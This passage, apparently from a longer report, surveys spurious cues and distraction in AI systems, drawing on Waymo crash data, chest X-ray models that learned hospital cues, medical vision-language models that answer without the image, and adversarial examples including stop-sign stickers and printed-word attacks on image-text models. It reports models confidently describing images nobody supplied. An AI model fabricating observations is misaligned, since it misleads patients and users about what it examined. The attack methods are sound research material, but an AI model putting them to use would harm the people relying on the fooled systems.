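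Other choices may favour Waymo. It counts a crash as causing serious injury only if a police report confirms the injury, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Only three crashes are confirmed, so another three would lower the reduction from 95 to about 90 per cent. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo also says that it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

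In *Rise of the machines*, an independent check, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used written crash reports to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks this down by city. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small.

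If anything, this method is biased against Waymo. It counts every driverless crash that should be reported, but only the human crashes that drivers did report, and people leave around half of all crashes unreported. The check is not fully independent, though, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the reports on its own crashes. It also covers only one company, since the others do not publish their mileage.

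*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of hitting the vehicle in front to being hit from behind was 0.12 for driverless cars, compared with 1 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues' results imply a similar ratio of 0.15 (0.09/0.60), since Waymo's rate of running into the back of others was 91 per cent lower than the human rate and its rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent lower.

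Jang also found that the car was empty in 52.1 per cent of driverless crashes. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap between the shares of driverless and human-driven crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, although empty cars may still explain some of the reduction in injuries.

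Jang's study includes a small test of distraction in the strict sense, though of a language model rather than a car. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide from each written report whether people would normally tell the police about the crash, with instructions on what to count and what to ignore. Edits that the model should have ignored changed its answer in about 18 per cent of cases. Changing only the company's name changed the answer in 14 per cent. Some of these changes may be noise. The wording of the reports also seems to have influenced the model. The record of where the vehicles touched showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the operators' text. Jang therefore used the contact record for the rear-end result.

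### What fewer crashes say about attention

These figures fit the claim that driverless cars have no lapses of attention. A driver who falls asleep or looks at a phone is likely to leave the road or hit the car in front, and Waymo's cars rarely do either. But the reductions are too large for attention alone to explain. If distraction plays a part in 29 per cent of human crashes, a driver who was never distracted but otherwise average would avoid at most 29 per cent of crashes. The rest of Waymo's advantage must have other causes, perhaps sobriety, obeying speed limits, better sensors or more cautious driving.

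We would learn more about attention by comparing driverless cars with sober people who keep their eyes on the road. Waymo has made this comparison in simulation, and Choi reports in *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe* that the company suggests its cars may be safer than even an ideal, always attentive driver. Nobody has measured a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

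Crash rates tell us even less about irrelevant inputs. Suppose a car brakes hard for a plastic bag drifting across the road. It has reacted to something that poses no danger, but this affects its crash rate only if a crash follows. If the car behind swerves and hits a third vehicle, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out, because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. (Police data have the same gap for human drivers.)

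Jang's data provide some indirect evidence about needless stopping. The driverless car was stationary in 64.7 per cent of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6.3 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Either the cars stop where people would keep moving, or they stop because they have detected the danger. Sudden braking doesn't seem to cause many rear-end crashes, since other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars. Sudden braking could still be common on empty streets. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scene with and without the irrelevant object, as they have done with altered road signs.

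### Stopped school buses

The school bus failures of 2025 show how much a crash rate can leave out. Every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm out, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, under the title *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

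CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Texas officials had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Texas cases.

The evidence suggests that the cars detected the school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, an article on the CarComplaints website, describes the cars as having stopped or begun to stop, which means the buses had already affected their behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions as fully functional, and no collisions occurred. The failure came later, when the buses' lights and stop arms should have kept the cars in place.

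On that reading, the cars gave too little weight to something relevant, but they may also have given too much weight to something irrelevant. The movement of other traffic might have prompted them to set off, although it doesn't change the duty to wait. Or the software might have treated the bus like a delivery van blocking the lane, which drivers are often allowed to pass. Engineers could tell these explanations apart by replaying one incident with the stop arm retracted and extended, and then with the other traffic moving and still.

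The system's training could also have lacked this situation, but the dates make that less likely. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the cars probably handled school buses better before the update.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include the whole period when the software was faulty. No car hit anyone, so the crash figures would have been the same if every car had stopped for the bus.

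### One fault in three thousand cars

The cars in the recall all ran software with the same fault, whereas a person who drives past a school bus because they were looking at a phone does not make drivers in other cities more likely to do the same.

If 3,000 people each meet a stopped school bus one morning, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing it illegally, about 30 will pass, with a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5.4. If 3,000 identical cars instead share a fault that makes them all pass illegally on 1 per cent of mornings, the average is still 30 illegal passes a morning, but there are none on 99 mornings in 100 and 3,000 on the other. The standard deviation is then about 298.

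Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, because cars with the same software meet different scenes. For *N* cars that each fail with probability *p*, the variance in the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between failures in any two cars. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example from 5.4 to about 30. Human lapses are not perfectly independent either, since many people drink on New Year's Eve, but nothing connects drivers as closely as shared software connects a fleet.

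Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that every affected car had new software by 17 November, a month after NHTSA opened its investigation. Nobody can update human drivers this way, and distraction's share of recorded US road deaths was 8 per cent every year from 2020 to 2024. But the update may not have fully fixed the problem. According to CBT News, the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update.

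Shared faults also make past crash rates a less reliable guide to the future. The intervals in the table assume that crashes are independent, and Waymo pools miles from many software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. That is a reasonable way to measure what its cars have done so far, but a new release can introduce the same fault into every car at once, and crash data from older software would not show it.

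## Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital

Some chest X-ray models learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The hospital was a real example of a spurious feature, like the blue courthouse stamp that predicted good attendance in the invented example.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, to detect pneumonia. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that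 labelled them also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers measured accuracy with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

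The model trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those estimates are rough. A third model, trained on data from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined and 0.815 in Indiana.

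The score of 0.931 is suspicious because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It could do better on the combined group by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The model scored 0.815 in Indiana, about the same as within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 is mostly because that score overstated how well the model detected pneumonia.

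Another network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

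### A high score without looking at the lungs

Suppose hospitals A and B each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 300 of the patients at A are ill but only 10 at B. Labelling every patient from A as ill and every patient from B as healthy would correctly identify 300 of the 310 ill patients, or 97 per cent. It would also wrongly label 700 of the 1,690 healthy patients as ill, or 41 per cent.

The AUC is the probability that the rule ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. With probability 0.968 × 0.586 = 0.567, the ill patient comes from hospital A and the healthy one from hospital B, and the rule ranks them correctly. With probability 0.420, they come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.567 + 0.420/2, or about 0.78. Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

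A model learns this rule because it lowers the training loss, not because its attention lapses. The stated objective was to find pneumonia, but training rewarded anything that predicted the label. Under the loss used in the bail study, a model with no information about individual patients does best by giving everyone the overall risk of 15.5 per cent, for an average loss of 0.43. Giving 30 per cent to patients at A and 1 per cent to patients at B lowers the average loss to 0.33, so the hospital cue alone removes almost a quarter of it.

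The cue is valid because patients at A are more likely to be ill, and a doctor who moved from B to A should expect more pneumonia. But a doctor already working at A knows which hospital her patients are in. She needs to know which of them are ill, and the cue can't help with that.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) examined this pattern across several fields in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the association behind it no longer holds. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) explains that if an easy feature is enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn it instead of the features that define the object. The traces left by a hospital's image processing are probably an easy feature because they are similar in every picture, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient.

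Two models can therefore have equal test scores and perform very differently in use. Suppose a second model ignores the hospital and reads the lungs well enough to match the hospital rule's score of 0.78 on the same 2,000 patients. At hospital C, where all the patients come from one place, the hospital rule's score falls to 0.5, while the second model may still score 0.78.

### The COVID-19 models

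The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the two-hospital example. Developers needed images of the new disease quickly, and many took all their positive cases from one source and all their negative cases from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They used 408 positive images from a public collection, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The models did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did well on images from their own source but poorly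 on images from elsewhere. Using simpler models did not eliminate the difference.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding the positive image's marker to the negative image multiplied its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). The reverse swap cut the odds on the positive image by a factor of about 280. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. These numbers come from a single pair of images, but maps of influential pixels frequently highlighted the markers in other images too.

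The classifiers also appeared to have learned some real signs of disease. The researchers trained another network to make negative images look positive, and it changed the opacity of the lungs in the way radiologists would expect, along with the markers and image borders. But DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. The practical harm was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

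### Medical models without the image

Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take a question as well as an image as input. The question gives them a second source of shortcuts. For example, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) notes that a model can learn from chest X-ray data that certain phrasings are almost always answered "yes".

Researchers test for this by keeping the question fixed and removing or changing the image. The image is relevant, so a model that still gives exactly the same answers has a problem.

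Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from clinical questions published by two medical journals. On the questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent. On those from JAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 84.8 per cent with images. Without them, Gemini fell to 74.9 per cent and o3 only to 82.7, so Gemini had depended more on the images even though the two models' original scores were almost identical.

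A model can score well without the image for legitimate reasons, since many questions describe symptoms that a doctor would also use. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on these with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It may have memorised some of the questions, since many are available online, or picked up patterns in the answer options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the more sensible response.

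In other tests, removing the image lowered accuracy by varying amounts. On radiology questions in *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese licensing exams, proprietary models averaged 77.3 per cent with the image and 68.1 per cent without it. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) found a larger drop in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which fell from 53.9 to 36.5 per cent without the image, on a test where guessing would give 25 per cent. Another small model fell below the guessing rate.

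Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six medical and general benchmarks when the images were missing. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On one medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 per cent with images and about 44 per cent without, so it kept two-thirds of its accuracy. Guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent, and subtracting that from both scores reduces the share it kept to about half.

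When asked about images that nobody had supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average, instead of pointing out that the image was missing. When asked for diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose upload failed could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis even though the model had no image to examine.

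Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This shows that the benchmark's text contains enough cues for a top score, but not that the other models used them.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested for this more directly by swapping in X-rays from other patients. They asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. If the correct answer for the new patient is the opposite, a model that reads X-rays perfectly will always change its answer. The results for the five systems that received both image and question were:

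- Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 48 to 54 per cent of their correct answers when the correct answer reversed, and about a quarter when it stayed the same.
- Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15 per cent when the correct answer reversed and 14 per cent when it stayed the same, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding.
- LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the image.

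A medical model that saw only the questions scored 55.3 per cent overall, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8 per cent on a part of the test where every finding was present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100. On the questions that required the image, Gemma led the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored 50 to 73 per cent.

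Some current medical models still depend heavily on cues in the question, although most of those in this test used the image to some extent. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the largest proprietary models, and we cannot tell from their swaps whether a model recognises the hospital.

### Testing elsewhere, balancing the data and removing the cue

Testing a model at other hospitals is the most obvious safeguard, and it exposed the problem in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies. But it only detects shortcuts, and it misses those that work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that learned to detect the tube could score well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction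 of the X-ray at new hospitals, so a model's performance there may also come partly from shortcuts.

A single external test also doesn't show how well a model will perform on later patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original data to 0.67 on a more recent set from the same institution.

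Balancing the data addresses the cause. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
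| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Once pneumonia was equally common at each hospital, the hospital no longer predicted it, and the model did about equally well at home and in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the imbalance had inflated the home scores. The evidence that balancing improves performance elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and 0.552 to 0.730 for the model in the top row. The balanced model also had the lowest home score of the five, so a developer who compared only home scores would have rejected it.

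Another approach is to train the model not to use the cue. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the choice often depends on how ill the patient is. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier against a second network that predicted the direction from the classifier's output, and penalised the classifier when those predictions were correct. The classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard model and earlier methods for handling such cues.

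Neither balancing nor this kind of training can fix data like the early COVID-19 collections. If every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another, the second source has no positive cases to balance with. An output with no information about the source would also have none about the disease, because the two labels are identical in the data.

Both remedies also require someone to know the cue in advance. Developers can balance the data by hospital only if they have recorded the hospital, and they can penalise the use of X-ray direction only if they have labelled it. The training data does not mark which predictive features are medical and which are spurious, so distinguishing them takes medical knowledge or data in which the two are not correlated.

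The Mount Sinai data show how easily people miss a cue. A network could tell images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department apart with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8). The researchers learned only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Balancing by hospital would have left this cue in place. Cropping out the metal token would not have hidden the hospital, since most other regions of the image also revealed it.

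Software can help search for cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular shortcuts, which found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that the detectors can recognise. Maps of the pixels that influenced a model's prediction can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, but a person still has to judge whether a highlighted area is medically relevant.

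Researchers can check whether a model uses the relevant evidence without knowing what else it might be using. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed only 6.3 per cent of an image-only classifier's correct answers, even though that classifier was the most accurate system at judging whether a finding was present. It could usually give the same answer from the rest of the image. Some of the remaining evidence may have been legitimate, such as a second affected area or a related sign of disease, and some may have been spurious, but the test cannot distinguish between them.

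## Small changes to images, accidental and deliberate

The hospital cues in X-ray data misled models because they correlated with the diagnosis across thousands of images. Changing a single image can also cause a classifier to make an error, even if the change is too small for a person to notice. Accidental changes, such as those from camera shake or file compression, are *incidental perturbations*. A change chosen to cause an error is an *adversarial perturbation*, and the altered image is called an *adversarial example*.

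Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described such examples in deep neural networks. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled every altered picture in one set "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

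Random changes did much less damage than chosen ones. One small network made no errors on the handwritten digits it had learned from, but chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread all of them. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5 per cent of the digits. Changes chosen for a slightly larger network also carried over to the small one, making it misread 20.3 per cent of the digits.

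### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a model that simply adds up its inputs is vulnerable to small, deliberate changes if it has enough inputs. Earlier explanations had instead attributed this vulnerability to the complicated, nonlinear behaviour of deep networks.

Such a linear model multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results to get a score:

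*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Suppose someone may change each input by at most *e*. Raising an input with a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering an input with a negative weight. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each input adds *e*|*w*ᵢ| to the score, and the total shift is

*e*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9.

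If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical size of a shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The chosen change is therefore about 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size.

If the score is the log odds that a photograph shows an ostrich, a score of −3 means a probability of about 5 per cent. The chosen change raises this to about 95 per cent, while a typical random change moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Random noise would have to alter each input by about one and a half times the full range from black to white to have the same effect as the chosen change. A classifier can therefore withstand any realistic amount of random noise and still fail when someone chooses whether to raise or lower each input.

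Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in a direction chosen to cause errors, which left the digits readable to people. A deeper network misread 89.4 per cent of digits after changes of the same size, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

The argument also helps to explain a later finding about deep networks. In a linear model, the most harmful change depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described one barely visible pattern that changed the label of most photographs and worked on several different deep networks.

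However, deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more nonlinearity between an image and its adversarial example than in a random direction. This challenges the linear explanation, which assumes that the network behaves linearly between the two. The linear argument still proves that a very simple model can have this weakness, but it is probably an incomplete account of deep networks.

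### Blur, weather and compression

Accidental changes to real images rarely raise or lower each pixel at random. Fog lightens whole regions of a picture and blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so the effects on the score need not cancel out. The changes are also usually much larger than 1/255.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test of accidental changes to images. They started with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and file compression, each at five levels of severity. They then tested networks trained only on clean photographs.

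Newer networks made fewer errors on the corrupted images. The error rate of ResNet-50, from 2015, averaged 76.7 per cent of the rate for AlexNet, from 2012, ranging from 57 per cent for changes in brightness to 89 per cent for frosted-glass blur. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9 per cent, against 43.5). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105 per cent of its figure. This suggests that the newer network did better on corrupted images because it was better at recognising objects in general. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, did improve on this measure, at 80.1 per cent of AlexNet's figure.

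When a severe corruption hides the object, an error is not a case of distraction, because the relevant part of the input is gone. Another of their tests avoids this problem by changing a photograph in steps so small that each version looks almost the same as the last. When the scale of the picture changed gradually, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its answer at 15.6 per cent of the steps. None of these changes in its answer were due to chance, because such a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. Some were probably minor, though, such as a switch between two similar breeds of dog.

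Hendrycks and Dietterich called these classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They based this on earlier comparisons, including one by Dodge and Karam in which people handled blur and noise better than even networks trained on those corruptions. The description may be too harsh for some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that the test treats every corrupted image as unexpected, even if the system has met the same corruption many times. A system whose camera has been in fog all morning could adjust to it. These networks are also old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

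A network's resistance to accidental changes is partly separate from its resistance to deliberate ones. Adversarial logit pairing was a training method meant to protect against deliberate changes. Other researchers soon found ways around it, but a network trained with it changed its answer 41 per cent less often under small accidental changes.

### Stickers and printed words

Someone who can only alter the object in front of the camera cannot add an invisible pattern to the image file. Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier mislabelled the sign as the researchers intended in 100 per cent of the laboratory images and 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the intended label was a speed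 limit sign.

A human driver would see the stickers and still stop. The experiment does not establish that a driverless car would fail to, because it tested a classifier, which labels an image that already shows a sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu and colleagues tested detectors in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) and found that the best ones of the time still recognised the altered signs. That result may not last, since somebody could design stickers to fool detectors.

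Printed words are a simpler way to mislead models that handle both images and text. Goh and colleagues showed this in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions. *QuISE* (2026) recounts that a misleading written label could override what the picture showed. For example, CLIP might identify a mug as a phone if the word "phone" was taped to it. Later work traced the problem to the part of CLIP that processes images, which does not keep written words separate from the things they name.

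This weakness is widespread among image-and-text models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which examines the problem in household robots, cites a test of 99 such models in which misleading words reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent. Words added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting.

An attacker can write a misleading word on a piece of paper without access to the model's weights. A slogan on a T-shirt or a brand name on a box could also mislead a model by accident. But models can't simply ignore writing, because the label on a bottle is often the best evidence of what is inside. Whether the words are irrelevant depends on the question. Printed text can also contain instructions, which are a separate danger for agents that act on what they read.

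### Flaws, or signals that people cannot see?

Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural images but fails on others. On that view, adversarial examples show that the network has not learned what a dog is. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network has learned something real. Photographs contain patterns that predict the right label very well but that a small change can reverse. They called these patterns *non-robust features*, and people cannot make sense of them.

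In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered each photograph in a set so that a trained network gave it the wrong label, then treated that label as correct. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat" because of changes that only the network responded to. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that the new network did well. The visible dogs could not have taught it to recognise cats, so the tiny changes must have contained usable information about cats.

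This is strong evidence that the changes are not meaningless. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the experiment does not show that the patterns belong to cats in general. Similarly, the hospital cue predicted pneumonia well in new patients from the same hospitals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a related doubt by examining non-robust features under other training methods. If a feature helps only networks trained in one way, it looks more like a shortcut than a property of the object.

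People may also be able to see some of these signals. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that several networks produced for the same image, and recognisable shapes appeared, including the outline of a frog. *The Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for some adversarial images more often than they would by chance.

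Both sides could be partly right. A pattern can be a useful clue in ordinary photographs, but relying on it can still be a fault when the picture plainly shows a dog. If the user wants the label a person would give, the small change is irrelevant and the classifier fails the test of invariance, however predictive the pattern is elsewhere. The dispute matters more for remedies, because if the patterns are useful, a classifier that ignores them should lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

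### Adversarial training and its cost

*Adversarial training* teaches a network with altered images. At each step, a program looks for a harmful change *d* to the training image *x*, within the permitted size *e*, and then adjusts the network to give the correct label *y* anyway. With *L* as the loss and θ as the network's weights, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; θ), *y*) ].

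The inner search has to start again whenever the weights change, because an alteration that caused errors before may no longer do so. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misread 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the altered digits, depending on the kind of noise. This is expected from the linear argument, since random noise hardly ever has the combination of signs that causes errors.

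Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models listed by RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand deliberately chosen changes. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a model still labels correctly after a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each collection of images. The last column gives the average difference in ordinary accuracy between all the robust models for that collection and normally trained models of the same or similar design.

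| Images | Largest change per input | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison dates from 2024, so the best scores on this ranking seem not to have improved since then. The estimates of accuracy loss for the CIFAR collections are rough, because Bunzel often had to compare a robust model with a normal one whose design was only similar. Each ImageNet comparison uses two models of the same design, but some of the normal models had an older training recipe, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. The loss fits the theory that networks normally benefit from using non-robust features,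 but it doesn't prove it, because learning to resist every permitted change is also a harder task.

Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data. Their best model reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they extrapolated from their results that this figure would level off near 90 per cent however much computing power developers used. People also scored about 90 per cent on the altered images in a small test, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label was wrong. An image labelled "horse", for example, might no longer look like a horse. Changes like these are relevant to the answer, so 90 per cent is a fairer target than 100.

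Adversarial training of this kind multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, to match people even on a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

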